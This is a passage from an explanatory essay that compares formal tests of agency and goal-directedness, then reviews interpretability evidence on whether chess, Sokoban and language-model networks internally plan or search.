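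Orseau, McGill and Legg also discuss three of Dennett's examples, without calculating anything. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The same applies to the pendulum. The second example, the thermostat, is the borderline case already described. The third is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can choose strong moves without the program's usual search through possible continuations. Describing the network as a device means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They conclude that there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network, even though it only reacts to the current position.

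This test therefore doesn't require a system to search, but the observer may have to. To predict the triangle as an agent, somebody first has to work out the best route to each balloon.

The answer also depends on how the observer weighs complexity. One natural method is to give shorter computer programs more weight. But a program for a device could include a general planner that takes a goal and works out the best action, so the device description would never be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour was. Orseau, McGill and Legg suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which gives less weight to device programs that contain a planner. If the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, though, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.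 They accept that observers with different knowledge or computing power could reasonably reach different answers.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, raises two objections to this comparison. If a system makes only one two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. The comparison also considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look like an agent trying to stop the water.

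Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a company would probably change its policy if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability p and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

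pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of reaching the cheese, so it should choose right. If the ice changes so that p is 0.25, that chance falls to 30 per cent, and the mouse does better by choosing left, because it will probably slip towards the cheese. A mouse that switches to left after learning about the ice is adapting to a change in the effects of its own actions.

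The test can also help separate ends from means. Suppose an experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues imagine that the thermostat's heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. If the set point is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room cools to 17 °C, and the thermostat leaves the heater on because the room is still too cold. At 23 °C it leaves the heater off, although switching it on would now cool the room. The thermostat keeps applying its old rule, so by this test it is not an agent.

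It passes only together with the process that designed it. *Discovering Agents* draws the same distinction for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a policy that no longer learns generally won't adjust. AlphaGo's policy network by itself would presumably fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, although it easily passes the one in *Agents and Devices*.

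Ashby's homeostat seems to do better than either, because it replaces its own settings when someone reverses a connection. If it passes the adaptation test, the test doesn't require planning, and a blind search through settings is enough.

A chess program is harder to classify. Suppose the rules change so that bishops move like rooks. A program with the old rules built in will keep planning illegal moves. If a programmer corrects the part that lists legal moves, the program will find good moves under the new rules with the same search and scoring. Kenton and colleagues require the system to be aware of the change, for instance through repeated trials, but it is unclear whether the programmer has informed the chess program or partly rebuilt it. Thermostats raise the same problem, because many have a switch marked "heat" and "cool", and flipping it would fix the reversed heater immediately.

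### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, noticed a related difficulty. The adaptation test requires someone to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but the label has no definition. Using the test, one can find an agent in a model with these labels but not in essentially the same model without them. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to measure the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

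They went back to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps predict what a system will do. Their measure starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A system pursuing that goal could be perfectly competent, hopeless or anything in between, so they consider every level of success. For each level they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal. They then choose the level that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

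G = max E[Σ (log₂ p(d) − log₂ (1/n))]

Here d is the choice the system makes, n is the number of options it has, and p(d) is the probability of that choice under the goal-based prediction. The sum covers all decisions, E is the average over the system's behaviour, and "max" means the best-fitting level of success is used. MacDermott and colleagues call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

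In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. For the goal of getting the cheese, it scores 0.28 bits if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, 1 bit if it always does, and 0 if it moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its choices equally well in reverse. They note that adding a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance would deal with this.

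The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A two-way switch can score at most 1 bit per decision, while a choice among 35 chess moves can score up to log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits. But a system reaches this maximum only if exactly one option is best, or exactly one is worst. If five of the 35 moves win and the goal is simply to win, we can't predict from the goal which of the five the program will play, and the score is log₂ (35 ÷ 5), or about 2.8 bits.

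The limit also grows with the number of decisions. A game of 40 moves, each with 35 options, has a maximum of about 205 bits. A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so its daily maximum is 1,440 bits. Comparing scores per decision doesn't fix the problem, because a heater with 1,000 power settings could score almost 10 bits per decision. More options allow stronger evidence that a system has a goal, but the number of options doesn't distinguish the heater from the chess program.

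MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell because more policies would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

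The researchers also used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the agent's choices. This second score stayed high as the assigned goal widened. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the assigned one. An unintended goal can therefore score higher than the intended one, much as Taylor's torpedo seemed to pursue a noise and not a ship.

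One of the paper's theorems has a similar implication. If a thermostat affects the comfort of the people in a house only through the temperature, it must score at least as highly for the goal of controlling the temperature as for making people comfortable, even if its designers cared only about comfort.

### Scoring a pendulum

MacDermott and colleagues' measure applies to any variable in a causal model, so we can try it on a pendulum, though they do not discuss one. Suppose someone releases the bob from rest, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and we treat the direction of its first movement as a choice between two options. The bob always moves towards the bottom, so for the goal of getting closer to the bottom it scores 1 bit, the same as the mouse that always goes to the cheese.

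If the observer instead records which way a lightly damped pendulum is moving at random moments, it will be moving towards the bottom in only about half of the records. The same pendulum then scores close to 0, although it still ends up at the bottom.

The pendulum's bit comes from the observer's decision to count two directions as options. A bob at rest on the right can't start by moving further right unless someone pushes it. The mouse's brain may also allow only one movement in any exact situation, so it is better to ask whether the bob would move differently if moving left took it away from the bottom. Kenton and colleagues' test checks for this kind of difference. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after such changes might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but their present measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed.

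MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly that. A system may also have a strong goal that involves something nobody measured, and then its score will be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

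### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure of it shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples change the mouse's maze. If the maze has no cheese, or has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other. They suggest that the measure makes any agent goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. This seems too strong, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available there, so a mouse desperately hunting for cheese gets the same score as one that doesn't care. That is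 a fair objection to testing a mouse in an empty maze, but an experimenter could test the two mice in a maze that contains cheese.

The objection about detail is harder to answer, because experiments can rule goals out but never leave exactly one. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, or any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. It may want the cheese now, or want to keep it for later. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else and see what the mouse does, but for every goal that fits the results, there is a slightly more specific one to test. The same problem arises with the thermostat. Holding the sensor at 20 °C, holding the room at 20 °C and keeping people comfortable are different goals, but they usually predict the same switching.

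Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can see each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The measure assumes one agent in a world that doesn't reason about it, and the standard ways of dealing with several agents need much more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. A chess program always faces an opponent. Someone could still score it against one opponent that plays in a fixed way, but the score might be different against another opponent.

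Looking inside a system does not automatically avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify each network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not store goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. However, somebody could probably have told the networks apart by giving them inputs from each task and seeing which they sorted correctly. The weights determine those answers, so they contained the information that the programs failed to find. The experiment shows only that raw weights are hard to read.

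### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument that starts from the account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They divide agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. Together, the four choices make up a *reference frame*.

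The boundary is the easiest case. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, someone holds a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. A thermostat's boundary could likewise include the furnace or stop at the sensor and switch.

Deciding where an action comes from also depends on the description. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not, but in a causal model the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues concede that their own method will label a mouse's position as the mouse's goal if the model includes the position but leaves out the cheese.

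Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such silly goals requires some further principle. A common choice is to prefer simple goals, but the behaviour alone doesn't require this choice.

Their last example concerns adaptation. A thermostat switches on when the room cools, which some would call adaptation because its output changes with its input, while others would say it never adapts because it always gives the same output for the same input. People who think feedback is enough for goal-directed behaviour disagree in much the same way with people who also want a system to revise its rule. If Abel and colleagues are right, the two sides may be using different standards for what counts as a change in behaviour, and no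 experiment on a thermostat will show which standard is correct.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical so far, and that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also tend to call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but a choice isn't arbitrary just because people have to make it. For example, a frame in which rocks try to convince observers that they are rocks predicts nothing more than "it is a rock" does. Abel and colleagues raise the possibility of choosing frames by how well those frames predict or explain, but leave it for future research.

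### Where the agent ends

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that whether a system counts as goal-directed depends mostly on where the observer draws its boundary. Samengo treats behaviour as goal-directed when many starting states lead to a few final ones, so that the system's entropy falls. Since physical laws are ultimately reversible, the information about the starting state can't vanish and must move outside whatever the observer calls the agent.

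The example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through only from right to left, so the gas ends up on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each of which could start in either chamber. Recording where they began takes 100 bits, but by the end they are all certain to be on the left, so the entropy of the gas has fallen by 100 bits. Someone who sees only the gas could reasonably say that it "wants" to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule came from, so its memory now contains the missing 100 bits. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the entropy has not fallen and there is no goal.

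By itself, this definition is far too broad, since it includes the cooling bar. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for someone to attribute a goal, but thinks people do so only when it lets them make good predictions with little effort. If the demon didn't work at weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" would give wrong predictions on those days, and a better description would have to include the demon's timetable. Someone who already understands heat flow doesn't need the idea that the bar wants to be at room temperature.

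*Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly presents agency as a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them. When a textbook says that a gas gets hotter if someone compresses it, the textbook treats the compression as a free choice and leaves out whatever caused the person to push the piston.

### What different observers can agree on

Even if every judgement about agency depends on a description, such judgements need not be arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on a frame can measure a train's speed and get the same answer. Similarly, people who agree on the boundary, the variables and the possible goals can calculate the same score for a mouse and test whether it predicts the mouse's next hundred choices. The comparison is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while nobody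 has produced such rules for converting an agency score from one description to another.

The reversed heater shows that two frames can lead to different verdicts without contradicting each other. If the boundary includes only the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues' test predicts that the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. If the boundary also includes the manufacturer, the test predicts that later models will have different wiring. Anyone can check both predictions, and both could easily be true. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

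Dennett gives a further reason to think that the patterns are real. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes part of his story about a Martian who predicts human behaviour entirely from physics and an Earthling who uses beliefs and desires. The Earthling overhears a phone call and predicts that a man will soon arrive home with a bottle of wine. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by charting a vast number of physical events. The Earthling would still be right if the man took another road or stopped at a different shop. Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "with great vigor", absorbing physical disturbances. A pendulum's return to the bottom absorbs disturbances too, but attributing desires to the pendulum adds nothing to its equation of motion.

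The two verdicts on AlphaGo's policy network are compatible for a similar reason. "Is it an agent?" combines two questions that have different answers for this network. One is whether it will choose strong moves in positions nobody has seen before, and the agent description predicts that it will. The other is whether it will change the sort of moves it chooses if the rules change and nobody retrains it, and the adaptation test predicts that it won't.

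*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts based on predicting behaviour vary with the observer and don't explain the causal mechanism behind an action. The second objection matters more for search. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the same score, in the same positions, to a program that examines a million lines of play and a table that lists the moves it chooses. To find out whether a system compares options before it acts, an observer has to look at how it chooses, or change something that only a system with the search could take into account.

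## Whether capable trained networks search

The accounts of agency also differ on whether a system can succeed across a huge range of situations without comparing options internally. Trained neural networks are a good test case because nobody writes their procedures by hand. Training adjusts millions of numbers until a network performs well, and researchers must then work out how it does so.

### From behaviour to structure

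Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* sets out the conjecture that a system behaving like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on his own version. Altair makes the closely related suggestion that success in many different worlds requires a model of the world. Dovetail calls the conjecture "pre-formal", and proving it would require exact definitions of agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure.

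If the conjecture is mostly true, people could learn something about how agentic a system is internally just by watching its behavior. If it is false, some systems could perform well in many environments without being built like agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

Without the word "probably", the conjecture is false, because a lookup table is a counterexample. Suppose a system receives one of 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps. In principle, someone could list every sequence of observations and write the best response beside each one. A system using this table would behave exactly like a skilled planner but would only look up the right row.

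The table needs 10²⁰ rows for the last step alone. Filling in a billion rows a second would take about 3,200 years, and at one byte per row the table would occupy 100 million terabytes. If only the latest observation mattered, as it nearly does for a thermostat, 10 rows would be enough.

A system small enough to build therefore has to compute its responses to a task like this one, but search is only one way to compute them. The heat pump that solved an equation and the energy rule that swung a pendulum upright did not search. A network might also combine thousands of rules of thumb, each useful in some situations. The useful version of the conjecture is about compact systems, and chess is a natural test of it because the game has far too many positions to list.

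### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching through future moves. They used Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. Producing these 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

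The network predicts a score for each legal move in the current position and plays the move with the highest score. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895.

Memorising positions cannot explain this. Each training score falls into one of 128 bands, so it takes 7 bits to store, and all the scores together take about 13 gigabytes, not counting the positions. The network's parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 1.1 gigabytes. The scores could be compressed somewhat, but the network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

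The network had some help from search when it played on Lichess. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves get nearly the same score, so the network might keep switching between winning plans and never finish the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, Ruoss and colleagues checked the scores with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed them, used Stockfish's top choice among the five.

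In choosing moves, the network also resembles the heater that predicted the results of three power settings. It has a list of candidate moves, about 30 in a typical position, and scores each one, so it arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of internal search. "Without search" here means that the network doesn't examine the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that goes straight from the position to a move. In a test with small networks, this direct version solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for the version that scores every move, though much of the gap seems to come from the direct version having fewer training examples.

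Examining the replies still helps. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose policy network suggests moves and normally guides a search:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
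| Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search would score about 96 per cent of the points against its own policy network. Better networks can narrow such gaps. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes newer networks from the Leela team. Ruoss and colleagues say these play better than their own networks at a similar size and use less computation. One of the newer Leela networks found the only drawing move in a position that tests whether a player recognises a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break down.

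The tournament compares networks with and without an external search program, but a network might also search internally. A transformer processes a position in a series of layers, and Ruoss and colleagues note that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a calculation. Researchers have to examine a network's internal computations to find out whether this happens.

### What a probe or an intervention can show

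Researchers mostly do this in two ways. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes an input. In an *intervention*, researchers change some of those activations and see what happens to the output.

In a room at 18 °C, the heater with three settings chose 4 kilowatts because it predicted that this would bring the room to 20 °C. Finding that prediction in the heater's memory with a probe would show that the information is there, but the heater might not be using it.

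Suppose an engineer overwrites this prediction with 23 °C, and the heater switches to 2 kilowatts. This shows that the prediction affects the choice, but a device that made only one prediction, and dropped to the next lower setting whenever that prediction was too high, would also switch to 2 kilowatts.

To show that the heater compares its options, the engineer also has to find the predictions for the settings it rejected and change one of them. If the engineer changes the prediction for 0 kilowatts to 20 °C, a heater that compares all three settings will choose 0 kilowatts, while the simpler device will still choose 2. Reading out a network's plan or changing it therefore isn't enough to show that the network evaluated any alternatives.

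### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Leela's policy network, without the search program that usually surrounds it. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them.

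In one puzzle, White has to sacrifice a knight on the square g6. A black pawn must take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, the network should contain information about the rook's later move before it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then reran the original position with the activations for one square at one layer copied from the changed position. The square of the player's *next* move, h4 in this example, was unusually important. Copying its activations at the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that, on average, would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying those of the most influential other square in each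 puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the one they had changed, would on average lower it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

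Leela's network therefore represents a later move in these puzzles and uses it to choose the first move. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle. They say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth, though a probe could read the fourth only with low accuracy. He also collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of roughly half. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other.

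This comes closer to showing that the network compares the two lines, because it represents moves from both and both affect its choice. But the move probabilities have to add up to 1. If two moves each have about 50 per cent and an intervention cuts the weight of one to a quarter of what it was, the other rises to about 80 per cent. The network could therefore build up support for each line's first move separately, without comparing the lines. Cruz also says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

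### Finding the right move and playing another

Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. About 46 per cent ended in checkmate, roughly half of those within two moves.

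Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

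The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Comparing the estimates for those two moves would therefore have fixed nearly all of these mistakes.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training might have taught Leela to prefer the wrong moves. During training, the policy network learns to predict which moves a full search will examine most. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of it went to the correct move, so the training target would have favoured the solution.

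The agent structure conjecture is that agent-like behaviour is probably a sign of agent-like structure. These results weaken the link in the other direction, from structure to behaviour, because Sandmann and colleagues found part of such a structure in a network whose output did not follow it. An observer who saw Leela miss an easy checkmate could wrongly conclude that the network never looks ahead.

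### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A small network called DRC learned the game by trial and error, without being given a search program or a model of how the boxes move. Its memory lasts from one step to the next, and it runs the same three layers three times before each move.

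Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Joining up these directions gave whole routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time.

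To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed its activations to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they made these changes in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Changes based on untrained probes worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

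These levels were specially made, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test of a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the direction the probe read for a box made the network push it in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. The changes often failed when they would have got a box stuck, which suggests that the plan is only one of the things that determine the network's moves.

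Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan in the network but little evidence of a search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the puzzles on which the network needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search program examined more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

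### How the Sokoban plan forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the network in much more detail. It reports that the network has separate maps of the grid for pushing boxes up, down, left and right. A high value on a square in the "right" map means that a box on that square should go right. If a box has to move two squares down and then two right, two squares have high values in the "down" map and two in the "right" map.

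The plan forms in stages:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It prefers to continue in a straight line, but it can turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path grow.
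4. Where paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the others.

The researchers tested whether these maps mattered by clearing what the maps had stored from earlier steps. This cut the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the parts that did not hold paths cut it by only 10.5 per cent. The maps outnumbered those other parts, but clearing only as many maps as there were other parts still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

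Extending a path backwards from a target resembles searching a maze by numbering its squares from the exit. The network also forms several partial plans and removes those that fail, so it does more than follow one fixed rule. But it selects the path with the highest values on these maps, and this mechanism doesn't have to predict how much reward each complete plan would earn. It seems fair to call this a search if the word covers competing partial plans. It is less clear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

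This may explain why the earlier paper found a plan but little sign of a search. Its definition of search allowed for partial plans, but it looked for a predicted value attached to each plan and found none. If paths compete only through how strongly the maps mark them, such values may not exist. A researcher who looks only for the kind of search a traditional chess program does could easily miss this competition.

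### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban network also plays better when it has more time. In the 2024 study, a six-step wait before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, while waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. (The later paper attributes the same gain to seeing the opening position ten times.) During the wait, the plan detected by the probes grew longer and more accurate.

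The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most likely to ruin the attempt. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the network might be gaining time to plan, so they made it wait six steps at the start, and about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions of the network that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving, and in these, standing still replaced many of the circles.

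A damped pendulum or a simple thermostat doesn't benefit from extra time, because its response depends only on its current state. The Sokoban network's first plan is often poor, and delaying an irreversible push gives it time to find a better one. This doesn't prove that the network compares plans, since a method that steadily improved a single plan would benefit too. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the plans, which makes it more likely that the extra time improves the plans.

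### Search in language models

A language model writes its output in small pieces, usually a word or part of a word. Each piece takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the calculation from the first layer to the last. A search could happen within one pass, as Leela's look-ahead does, or over many passes, with the model writing down possibilities and reading them back. A model with tools can also try things out and observe the results.

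The best-known example of planning that the text itself does not show comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who found that a model writing rhyming verse had already chosen a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it. When they suppressed that word inside the model, it wrote a line that ended differently. The early choice therefore affected what came next, although this result alone doesn't show that the model compared possible rhymes.

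Written reasoning can contain a much more obvious search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the example of a model looking for the largest zero of

x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120

The model applies the theorem that any whole-number solution must divide 120, which leaves 32 candidates. It tries 1 and gets 52, then −1 and gets 198, then 2 and gets 0. It divides out that solution, factors what remains, and finds the other two solutions, −12 and 5, without testing any more candidates. The answer is 5. The model generated and tested candidates, but the theorem it had learned reduced the infinitely many numbers it might have tried to 32.

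However, the text may not be an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Achille and Soatto note that models sometimes get the right answer after writing only a row of dots. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that written reasoning can be a plausible explanation produced after the fact. One could check by editing the text. If someone changed the result for x = 2 from 0 to 10, a model that relied on its tests should go on to another candidate. If the model still gave the same factor, it would have found it some other way.

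### Search by acting

When a language model can use tools, part of the search may happen outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a common design in which the model writes some reasoning and a request, such as a web search or code to run. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the program stops it.

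Suppose such a system has to fix a software bug. The model proposes a change, the program runs the tests, and if any fail, the model proposes another change, until every test passes. This is a search of the world, like the homeostat moving to a new setting whenever the last one failed. The model may never compare two changes within a single pass or in its written reasoning, but the whole system tries several and keeps one that works.

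In these systems, the surrounding program often controls which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets, what stays in its memory and when it stops. The same model can therefore be reliable in one set-up and erratic in another. A researcher who studied only the model's activations could miss the loop that does much of the searching. Whether we say the AI searches then depends on whether we mean the model or the whole system, much as the verdict on the reversed thermostat depended on whether its manufacturer counted as part of the thermostat.

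As with the homeostat, trying things out can do damage. A failed test is harmless, but if the model deletes the only copy of a file, a second attempt may be useless.

### Computation and time

Whether a system improves with extra computation is a clue to how it works. A single pass through Leela's policy network always has 15 layers, so the network cannot spend longer on a hard position, although the search program around it can. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full engine solves puzzles that the policy network solved at an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output. It needs more search than it would if it used the moves favoured by the second-to-last layer, because the final layer favours other moves over the solution.

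But improvement with more time is not enough to show that a search is any good. Achille and Soatto consider tasks where a checker can recognise a correct answer, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A system could solve any of these by trying every possible answer, given unlimited time, so learning is useful mainly because it saves time. They build on an older result about a universal solver, a program that can solve any such task by in effect trying out all possible methods. The time it takes is at most

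2^ℓ × T

where T is the time the best specialised method would take and ℓ is the length of that method's description in bits. If the method takes one second and its description is 40 bits long, the limit is about 35,000 years. If experience provides parts of the method in advance, so that only 10 bits are left to find, the limit falls to 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto prove a related result, that the greatest possible speed-up grows exponentially with the amount of information the training data share with the solution.

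Their argument is theoretical and covers only tasks with a reliable checker, but it helps explain why some capable networks do little visible searching. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network replaces most of a search with judgements learned from 24 years' worth of Stockfish's calculations. At the other extreme, Achille and Soatto warn that a very large model with enough computing power could solve problem after problem by brute force, without learning anything that would make the next one faster to solve. It might be just as accurate as a model that had learned better methods, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.
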